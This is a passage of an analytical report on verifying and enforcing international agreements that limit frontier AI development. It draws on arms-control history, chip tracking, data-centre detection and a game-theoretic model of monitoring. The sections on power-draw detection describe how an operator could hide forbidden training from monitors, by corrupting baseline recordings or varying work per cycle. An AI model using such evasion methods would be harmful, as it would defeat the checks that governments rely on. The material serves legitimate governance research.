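The Soviet Union next violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles. The treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only along its borders and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide a defence of the interior. Around 1979 the Soviet Union began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. American satellites spotted it in 1983. Soviet officials claimed that it would track objects in space, which the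 treaty allowed, but it looked just like their early-warning radars.

The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. In 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation, and the Soviet government agreed to tear down the radar, which had never operated. Soviet officials had apparently chosen the site because building on the permafrost further north would have cost more.

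The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, but their right to inspect each other's sites ended in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began flight-testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The United States said Russia first fired it from a fixed launcher to a range of more than 500 km, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then from a mobile launcher to a range of less than 500 km. Each test looked lawful, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

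In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia first denied that the missile in question, the 9M729, existed, and later claimed that its range was just under 500 km, the point at which the treaty's ban began. It also accused the United States of violations, including installing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and within three weeks tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, while Russia kept the 9M729.

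The fourth case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out gases that destroy the ozone layer. It required China to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling more slowly than expected since 2012, so someone was probably making it again. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced roughly half of the extra emissions to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using the gas.

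The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their pre-2013 level. Companies trying to save money, rather than the Chinese government, seem to have been responsible. An AI company could likewise break a limit that its government meant to keep.

In all four cases, the first public accusation came about four to six years after the violation began. The outcome depended partly on what the violator stood to lose. The Soviet Union gave up a half-built radar and China gave up a cheap foaming agent, but Russia kept a missile it wanted. The Soviet biological programme outlasted the first accusation by more than a decade because nobody outside could prove it existed.

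### Treaties that both sides kept

START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each government declared what it had and where, and the other sent inspectors at short notice to check the declaration. Inspectors carried out more than a thousand inspections in 15 years. Both sides met the limits by the 2001 deadline, although they argued over details until the treaty expired.

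Neither side had much reason to cheat. Each could still destroy the other after the cuts, so hiding a few dozen warheads would have changed little. Hiding that many could have mattered much more if each side had kept only ten warheads.

The Montreal Protocol has ended almost all production of the gases it first covered, including CFCs. Members agreed not to trade these gases with countries that stayed outside, rich members paid poorer ones to switch, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. When Russia could not meet its 1996 deadline, it told the other members. Foreign donors helped pay to close the Russian factories that made these gases, and production there stopped in 2000. Some Americans broke the law, and CFC smuggling became a serious problem for customs officers in Miami.

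By contrast, many states neglect their duties under the Paris Agreement on climate change. According to Finke, only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted new climate plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. The United States has twice decided to leave. Changing how a country produces energy costs much more than replacing a refrigerant, and the agreement has no comparable ban on trade with outsiders.

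Inspections help only if states use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no member has ever done so. Britain did not ask for one in 2018, even after it accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a military nerve agent. Russia, which denied the accusation, had announced months earlier that it had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons.

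### Leaving openly

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. Finke quotes President George W. Bush's explanation that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Bush did not claim that Russia was cheating. Russia responded by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018, Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences, including the Poseidon torpedo, and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

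The nuclear deal with Iran is a clearer case of a democracy abandoning an agreement that an authoritarian state was keeping. In 2015, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and to accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, although it twice briefly exceeded its heavy water limit. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept to the enrichment limit for another year, then broke it in stages and reached 60% in 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

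Critics of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had some reason for distrust, since Iran had earlier hidden enrichment plants from the IAEA and several of the deal's limits were set to expire after 10 or 15 years. But after the United States withdrew in 2018, other governments could reasonably conclude that complying with an agreement with Washington does not guarantee its benefits beyond the next American election.

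When Russia suspended New START, the 2010 successor to START, it openly breached the treaty but promised to keep complying in part. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) recounts that inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. Putin announced the suspension in February 2023, saying he could not let Americans inspect Russian nuclear sites while they and their NATO allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. When relations are bad enough, a government can come to see inspections meant to reassure a rival as helping that rival choose targets.

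Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits, and both governments said they were doing so, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The United States stopped sending Russia data. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but could not be sure without inspections.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over half a century. Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did too. Trump declined the offer and said he would seek a wider agreement that included China, as the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* recounts. Each side could defend its position, but Putin's offer did not include the inspections he had stopped, and Trump gave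 up existing limits to pursue an agreement that China had already refused to discuss.

Nothing has replaced New START. The day after it expired, the Kremlin said both sides recognised the need for talks as soon as possible. By late September its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was saying talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their joint statement.

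China has resisted limits that would leave it with far fewer weapons than the United States and Russia. Those two countries each have about 4,000 warheads, Fox News reports, while China may have about 1,000 by 2030. Trump said on the morning of the summit that China was willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads. Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks, so China may be slightly more open to negotiating. But China declined to continue nuclear arms control talks with the United States after their last meeting, in November 2023, because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Talks on AI could break down for the same reason.

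In these cases, authoritarian states did most of the secret cheating, while the United States made many of the open withdrawals. Secret cheating is more dangerous if the other side keeps complying for years without knowing about it. An open withdrawal at least gives the other side time to respond, but it destroys trust that the next negotiators will need.

### Whether regime type predicts compliance

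The legal scholar Dothan argues that autocracies care less about long-term costs, so they will break a treaty when doing so helps their leaders survive, even if it damages the country's reputation. The IAEA's findings fit his argument. The agency has formally declared six countries in breach of their duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six had authoritarian governments at the time of their secret nuclear work.

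Comparing how often states have broken the NPT makes democracies look better than they should, because India and Israel never signed it and so could not break it. Democracies have also violated treaties they did sign. In the 1920s, the army of democratic Germany secretly trained pilots and tested poison gas in the Soviet Union, which violated the Treaty of Versailles. A British newspaper and a member of the German parliament exposed the work in 1926, but it continued until 1933. Germany had signed that treaty under duress, so the case is weaker evidence of how states treat agreements they join willingly.

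Regime type matters less in statistical studies than in Dothan's account. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, examined a voluntary promise to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Among governments that had made the promise, democracy had almost no effect on whether they kept it. Respect for the rule of law mattered much more, and moving from a low to a high score cut the probability of a violation by 45 percentage points. Governments also broke the promise more often when their neighbours did. Those with more capable civil services broke it more often too, probably because currency controls take skill to run.

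Simmons attributes compliance largely to investors, who avoid countries that break their word. Her results are therefore hard to apply to weapons or AI, where a violation might stay secret. They also won't reassure people who distrust China, because its courts answer to the Communist Party. But they suggest asking whether a government obeys its own laws, and it is fair to ask this about the United States too.

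Promises to fight for an ally may be a better comparison, since a state can risk its survival by keeping one. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) that states honoured such promises about 75% of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a rate of only 50%, which fell from 66% before 1945 to 22% afterwards. Because the rate varies so much by period, it is a poor basis for predicting what a government will do about AI.

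Researchers also disagree about which allies are reliable. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, questions the common view that democracies honour alliances more often. Nieman and Gibler find no difference in reliability between regimes once they account for how threatening a state's surroundings are. Countries in peaceful regions become democratic more easily, so peace may explain some of the reliability credited to democracy.

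Democracies also differ in how well they keep international agreements. Rickard's *Democratic Differences* found that, among democratic members of the world trade system between 1980 and 2003, governments elected from single-member districts, as in the United States, broke the system's rules more often than those elected by proportional representation. Local industries can put more pressure on politicians who depend on one district, and a company with a large data centre might do the same.

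These studies do not justify assuming that a dictatorship will cheat or that a democracy will comply. None of them covers a secret programme that could decide which state dominates the world, where the temptation to cheat would be much greater.

### Promises that states already meant to keep

A high rate of compliance may show only that states sign treaties that suit them. A country with no interest in nuclear weapons will keep a promise not to build any, but the treaty will not have changed its behavior.

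Simmons estimated that, with economic conditions held equal, a country that had made the IMF promise restricted payments 69% of the time, compared with 87% for a country that had not. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein argued that this gap largely reflected which governments chose to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract willing states and still restrain them later, and they criticised von Stein's statistical method. In a later review, Simmons acknowledged that almost all studies of treaties face serious problems of this kind.

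The NPT has the same problem. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that only North Korea has left the treaty and that no country has built nuclear weapons while under its safeguards. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from its members' intentions. They estimated how likely each country was to join in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join.

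CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports Fuhrmann and Lupu's finding that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members. If those chances stayed constant, about 21% of members and 75% of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons at some point over 20 years. However, governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so Fuhrmann and Lupu could not fully account for them. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

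The NPT could restrain a state whatever its intentions were when it joined. CSIS describes a government that wants nuclear weapons but has inherited the treaty from its predecessors. It may hesitate to expel the inspectors, because that would reveal its plans to countries that could impose sanctions or attack. An AI agreement could work similarly if it put inspectors in place while both governments still supported the agreement. A later government could not then shut them out without alerting its rival.

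### How much of this an AI agreement could copy

States kept their promises most reliably where others could check the terms, where cheating would gain them little and where compliance kept bringing benefits. Others could check an AI agreement if it limited things that inspectors can count, such as chips and large data centres. A promise not to build "dangerous" AI would be much closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how INF inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No test can yet determine as objectively what harm an AI system might do.

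Checking compliance with an AI agreement would also have to be much faster. A delay of four to six years before an accusation did limited damage when the violation was a radar or a foaming agent. But China is only months behind the United States in AI, so a hidden project could overtake the leader long before an accusation that slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the most serious violators would be states with ample money and skill to hide their work.

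AI differs most from START in how much a state could gain by cheating. If advanced AI brings only a modest military or economic advantage, a violator would gain something but could not escape retaliation. But a single successful violation might be enough to dominate all other states if the first to build superintelligence could do so. Even small gains do not ensure compliance, since the Soviet Union cheated with a biological programme of doubtful military value when it ran little risk of getting caught.

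Treaties can provide benefits gradually as countries comply. Under the Montreal Protocol, poorer countries received money as they closed factories that made ozone-depleting chemicals. Releasing chips to China in stages could serve the same purpose. But Iran lost most of the benefits it was promised under the 2015 nuclear deal when the United States withdrew in 2018, so China would probably want some of its benefits in advance.

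The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because companies could replace the chemicals it restricted. Foam makers who gave up CFC-11, for example, could buy another gas that did the same job. This would be hard to copy in an AI agreement, because a government that agreed not to develop more capable AI could keep using its existing systems but would have no substitute for the abilities it gave up.

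## How a secret advance would be detected, and how much time that leaves

A government that stopped making its AI more capable would want to know quickly if its rival kept going. Under earlier arms and environmental treaties, about four to six years passed between the start of a violation and the first public accusation. With AI, a state might have only months to respond to a rival's secret advance (hidden development beyond what an agreement allows) before losing its position. The length of this response window determines how good the checks have to be.

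Most verification plans track chips. Each state declares its chips and data centres, inspectors count the chips and check what they are used for, and intelligence agencies and others search for undeclared sites.

### Declaring and counting chips

Inspectors can compare what they find with what a state has declared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let states leave very little out of their declarations. It proposes that nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) together outside a monitored site.

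Inspectors could start work at declared sites at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras to show whether any leave the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds the nuclear inspection practice of checking a building's design for hidden rooms during construction. These methods fail if a state keeps inspectors out or does not declare a site.

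New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Inspectors would mainly have to watch TSMC, the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Building a secret factory for leading chips is not feasible for now. But the paper covers only whether tracking is technically possible. Inspectors would also need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips, and Beijing might refuse to grant it.

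Many older chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million only to China, and about 3.4 million belong to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Chips smuggled into China will be among the hardest to trace.

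### Checking what declared chips do

A pause would let people use existing models but not train more capable ones, and both kinds of work run on the same chips. The surest check available today is to switch the chips off and keep monitoring them. But this would deprive a country of AI it already relies on, so researchers are looking for checks that let permitted work continue.

In one method, the operator records what its chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of that work on computers they trust to see whether the results match. An operator could design code or data to fool this test, and nobody has yet solved that problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists cryptographic proofs of training as still needing research and finds no prototype of a system that would require several parties to approve a training run before it starts.

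Chips could record their own work, but inspectors would have to trust the chips' maker, which may be a company in the country under inspection. Devices on the network could also copy the data that passes between chips. The strongest version of this method would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips, and the data would have to be unencrypted or come with a decryption key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster without a processor that both sides trust.

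Electricity use may be easier to measure without trusting the operator. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current during permitted work. A program then checked for departures from that pattern. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training and caught all 188 episodes of training slipped in among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

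The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would set off more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings before they could act on them.

An operator could also corrupt the original recording by training a model while the inspectors were recording. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work made the program miss every sample of a training run that shared the chip with permitted work. The program still recognised undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only on that would have thought it was working.

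A single power meter for a whole data centre would be simpler. When thousands of chips train one model together, they calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that their method could detect this rhythm in at least 96% of five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without training.

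The best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found was to vary the amount of work in each training cycle. It hid training in up to 73% of the samples, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result, which would make a secret advance slower and more expensive. However, the study used simulated power readings, and other work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

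Inspectors might also use power readings to limit how much computation an operator could hide, even if they could not tell what the computers were doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the hidden computation consistent with a given power record.

A pause that covered research into better algorithms would be harder to check, because AI systems can do some of that research while they appear to be in ordinary use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning everything users ask the models and everything the models write. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so scanning would give high confidence only if inspectors monitored almost all the relevant clusters. It would also give whoever did the scanning access to many private conversations.

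### Searching for undeclared sites

Cooling equipment usually makes a data centre recognisable from above. A larger site needs more of it and could break a limit on training sooner. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek's R1 model. The last column of the table shows roughly how long a site would take to reach that limit if each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed.

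| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might see | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9 to 10 months |

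Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site of 1,000 chips could therefore escape notice and still break the limit in a month. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but the 10 MW figure holds only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

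Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A 0.1 MW site would not stand out among millions of commercial customers. Investigators would also need the utility's cooperation, which a cheating government could block. A hidden site may be easier to spot during construction than after it is finished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes tracking chips as more promising than searching for buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites.

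Insiders could reveal work that cameras and satellites miss, and large AI projects have many of them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings between employees and inspectors, all of which could begin without new technology. But a government could restrict the secret work to a small group of people it trusts and watches, and that group could shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

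The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that even a large workforce can keep a secret for years. But the Soviet Union did not let foreign inspectors meet its scientists privately. A formal whistleblower scheme might therefore make detection more likely, though an engineer who used it could still face prison.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which cites Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification. The United States and China could similarly use their intelligence agencies to watch each other without permission. But evidence from a spy or an intercepted message is hard to show to other countries without exposing the source, and the accused government will probably deny it.

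### What inspectors could give away

A state may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that shows enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens a state's security. If no monitoring can do both, rivals will keep arming, even though they would all be better off with an agreement. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information gathered to check an agreement can also reveal a state's other capabilities or its targets.

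Checking for a secret AI advance could expose sensitive information, which is a serious problem. With a list of data centres, a rival would know where to aim its missiles. An inspector who repeated part of a training run would need the developer's code and data, and a device that copied network traffic might capture the model's parameters. The United States would have more to lose from leaked parameters because its models are ahead. China might worry more about showing a better-armed rival which buildings matter most. Putin raised a similar objection to American inspections when he suspended New START.

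Checks that reveal less tend to be less certain. A power meter reveals almost nothing about a model, but it cannot distinguish permitted training from forbidden training of the same size. One possible compromise is to repeat the work on a small cluster that both countries guard, and let only the result leave the building. Nobody has built such a cluster for this purpose. Until someone does, negotiators will probably have to choose between checks that could leak secrets and checks that a determined cheater might evade.

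### Why a fixed cap grows weaker

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so training a model of a given ability takes less compute each year. Under a cap fixed at 10^24 operations, the best legal model would therefore become more capable even if everyone obeyed the cap. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen before their proposed agreement could take effect, which is partly why they want restrictions on research.

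Lowering the cap would keep dangerous models illegal but make violations harder to find. If training a dangerous model in a given time takes 10,000 H100s today and that number halves every year, 1,250 would be enough after three years. The site would have shrunk from one that satellites can usually recognise to one that looks like a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as compute needs fell, the search for hidden sites would fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would work for longer, but would cost more because more people could break the rules.

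Small errors would matter more too. If inspectors could account for 98% of a country's compute, the missing 2% might be harmless at first but enough for a dangerous training run a few years later. Baker stressed in a 2023 study that an AI treaty needs quick detection and rules that change with the technology. Negotiators might struggle to agree on each new limit, because a lower cap would place new burdens on countries that had done nothing wrong.

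### How much monitoring is enough

Imperfect checks can still deter a state that has enough to lose by getting caught. Gan calculates how good the checks would have to be in an example where a leader and a follower agree to a 36-month pause, during which both continue their safety research. Each state values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. A state that advances alone gets all of the control. If both advance or neither does, each expects half. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development lowers a state's total by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

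| Outcome for the state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, so both would cheat. But a state that discovers cheating in time through monitoring will restart its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6. The cheating state then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

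Let m be the rate at which monitoring finds a secret advance, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that a cheat escapes for the whole window is e^(−mw). A state will keep the agreement if cheating pays no more than compliance:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms gives the deterrence condition, m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w. Halving the window therefore doubles the detection rate needed to deter cheating.

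Each state must also do at least as well under a monitored pause as in a race. Gan sets each state's loss from monitoring at 27m. Before that loss, the pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

With a 12-month window, deterrence requires m to be about 0.032, which is within this limit. That much monitoring leaves each state with 1.64, still well above the 1.0 it would get from a race. The shortest window that works is 6.89 months (0.383 divided by 0.0556). At that length, the monitoring needed for deterrence equals the most the states would accept.

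At the lowest rate that deters cheating, monitoring would have only about a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time. That is enough to deter a state because it would lose 1.5 compared with compliance if caught and gain only 0.7 if not. Many governments would not find this reassuring, since a rival that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. A 90% chance of catching the advance within 12 months would require a monitoring rate m of about 0.19, more than three times what the two states would pay for.

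Past treaties suggest that even the lower standard could be hard to meet. If a secret AI project took five years to find on average, about as long as the first accusations took in the four earlier cases, m would be about 0.017, and meeting the standard would require a response window of 23 months. Sensors might detect a project at a declared site much sooner, but a project at an undeclared site might still take that long to find.

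### Why the time runs out

Gan's 12-month window is the time a follower six months behind would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is longer than the six-month lag because followers progress partly by learning from the leader, and they have less left to learn as the gap closes. Suppose a follower closes 3.4% of the original gap each month through its own research, and 13.3% of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. At first it closes almost 17% of the original gap a month, and at that rate it would catch up in six months. But it gains less from the leader as the gap shrinks, so it needs 12 months.

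The catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, where G is the gap, a is the amount of it that the follower's own research closes each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan's full model also lets compute grow and AI speed up research. In that model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Gan derived that share from the assumed lag and catch-up time, so it is not a measurement of how much China learns from American work.

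During the pause neither side's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but that research capacity doubles only once a year because extra compute brings diminishing returns. If the follower starts cheating later in the pause, it can use more compute to catch up, so the leader has less time to respond even though the visible gap is the same.

| Month in which cheating starts | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
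|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would leave each state with less than the 1.0 it could get from a race, so neither would agree to fund it. If monitoring cost half as much, the states could do twice as much of it, and a window of 3.45 months would be enough. The agreement would then have support until month 31.8, when the pause would have only about four months left, too little for a state that cheated to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

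A slow response also shortens the agreement. Support would end at month 14.8 if the leader needed one month to restart its programme, and at month 10.9 if it needed two. States could gain time by committing to equal safety research and verifying it, because this would make the pause safer and so more valuable. In Gan's example, such a commitment extends support to month 25.5.

Limiting the growth of compute should also make support last longer, since support would end sooner, at month 10.9, if compute doubled every three months instead of six. Inspectors can track new chips more easily than they can find hidden sites, so a limit on chip production may be one of the more practical ways to make a pause last.

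This is a problem for any deal that offers China more chips in return for restraint. In Gan's example, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement could then begin only if monitoring were much cheaper than Gan assumes. This strengthens the case for instead offering China computing power from data centres under inspection, provided the inspectors could stay.

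### How much weight the dates can bear

Month 18.9 is the result of illustrative assumptions, not a forecast. Gan's paper is new and unreviewed, and Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The lag and the catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates for the United States and China. The pause also begins once AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers, not with today's systems. Gan's conclusion that a fixed gap can hide a shrinking response window is much more reliable than any of the dates.

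Changing some of the assumptions moves the date substantially. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause and support would end at month 10.8. Gan also assumes, rather than derives, a 12-month window for the leader to cheat. If growing compute shortened that window too, support could end at month 12.4. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask about this, since the United States has far more compute to use in breaking out of the pause.

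Gan assumes that a follower that cheats gains an important advantage if it overtakes the paused leader, even temporarily. In the same scenario, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. If only that level mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat. But a temporary lead in cyber operations could still do a great deal of damage.

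Monitoring in Gan's model never raises a false alarm, and both governments accept whatever it finds. Real findings would be more open to dispute, like those about Russia's 9M729 missile, which Moscow at first said did not exist. Months of argument over an ambiguous power reading would use up the time left to respond. Gan's cost of monitoring also leaves out the risk, described by Coe and Vaynman, that inspections might expose a state's secrets. Including it would reduce the amount of monitoring either side would accept.

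Deterrence works in the example only because the leader would rather race than wait once it discovers cheating. Gan also tries the much higher risks of the original scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At those risks, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting, and a follower that knew this would have little to fear from getting caught. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough that the leader's threat to race is believable, but at the original monitoring cost the agreement has support only until month 10.4.

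## What happens to a state that cheats, refuses to join or leaves

Detection deters a government from cheating only if it expects to be punished when caught. No court or police force could make the United States or China obey an AI agreement, so the other parties would have to apply pressure themselves. They could cut off the offender's supply of chips, sabotage its AI projects, resume their own development or withdraw the agreement's benefits.

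### Denying chips

Under American export controls introduced in October 2022, companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell China AI chips above a set level of performance. The rules also cover chips from foreign factories that use American technology. All advanced chip factories use it, so TSMC has to comply in Taiwan. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some less advanced equipment. China therefore struggles both to buy the best chips and to make its own.

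Nvidia at first designed chips to fit just inside the US export limits. The 2022 rules applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The US closed this gap in October 2023, and Nvidia then brought out the H20. It has about 15% of the H200's computing power but over 80% of its memory speed, so it is good for running large models but poor for training them.

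The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share. The same day, the Justice Department revealed a case against smugglers who had shipped, or tried to ship, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some labeled with the name of a made-up company. A January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review and capped sales of each chip to China at half the number sold in the United States.

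The controls have limited China's compute much more than the quality of its models. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and smuggled chips may make up a third of that, yet its best models are only six to eight months behind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He had an interest in saying so, but Huawei's output figures support his claim.

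Supporters of the controls argue that a country with several times its rival's compute can slow down for safety work without immediately falling behind, and can offer to relax the controls in exchange for restraint. Opponents reply that the controls push China to make its own chips and convince Beijing that Washington wants to keep it weak.

China began pushing for self-sufficiency before the export controls, setting up a national chip fund in 2014. In 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip even after Washington had allowed the sales, so lifting the controls now would probably not end the push. But the controls did give Huawei customers who would otherwise have chosen Nvidia. Both sides may therefore be right about different periods. American bargaining power will shrink as Huawei makes more chips, and in 2025 the United States traded some of it for revenue rather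 than for limits on Chinese AI.

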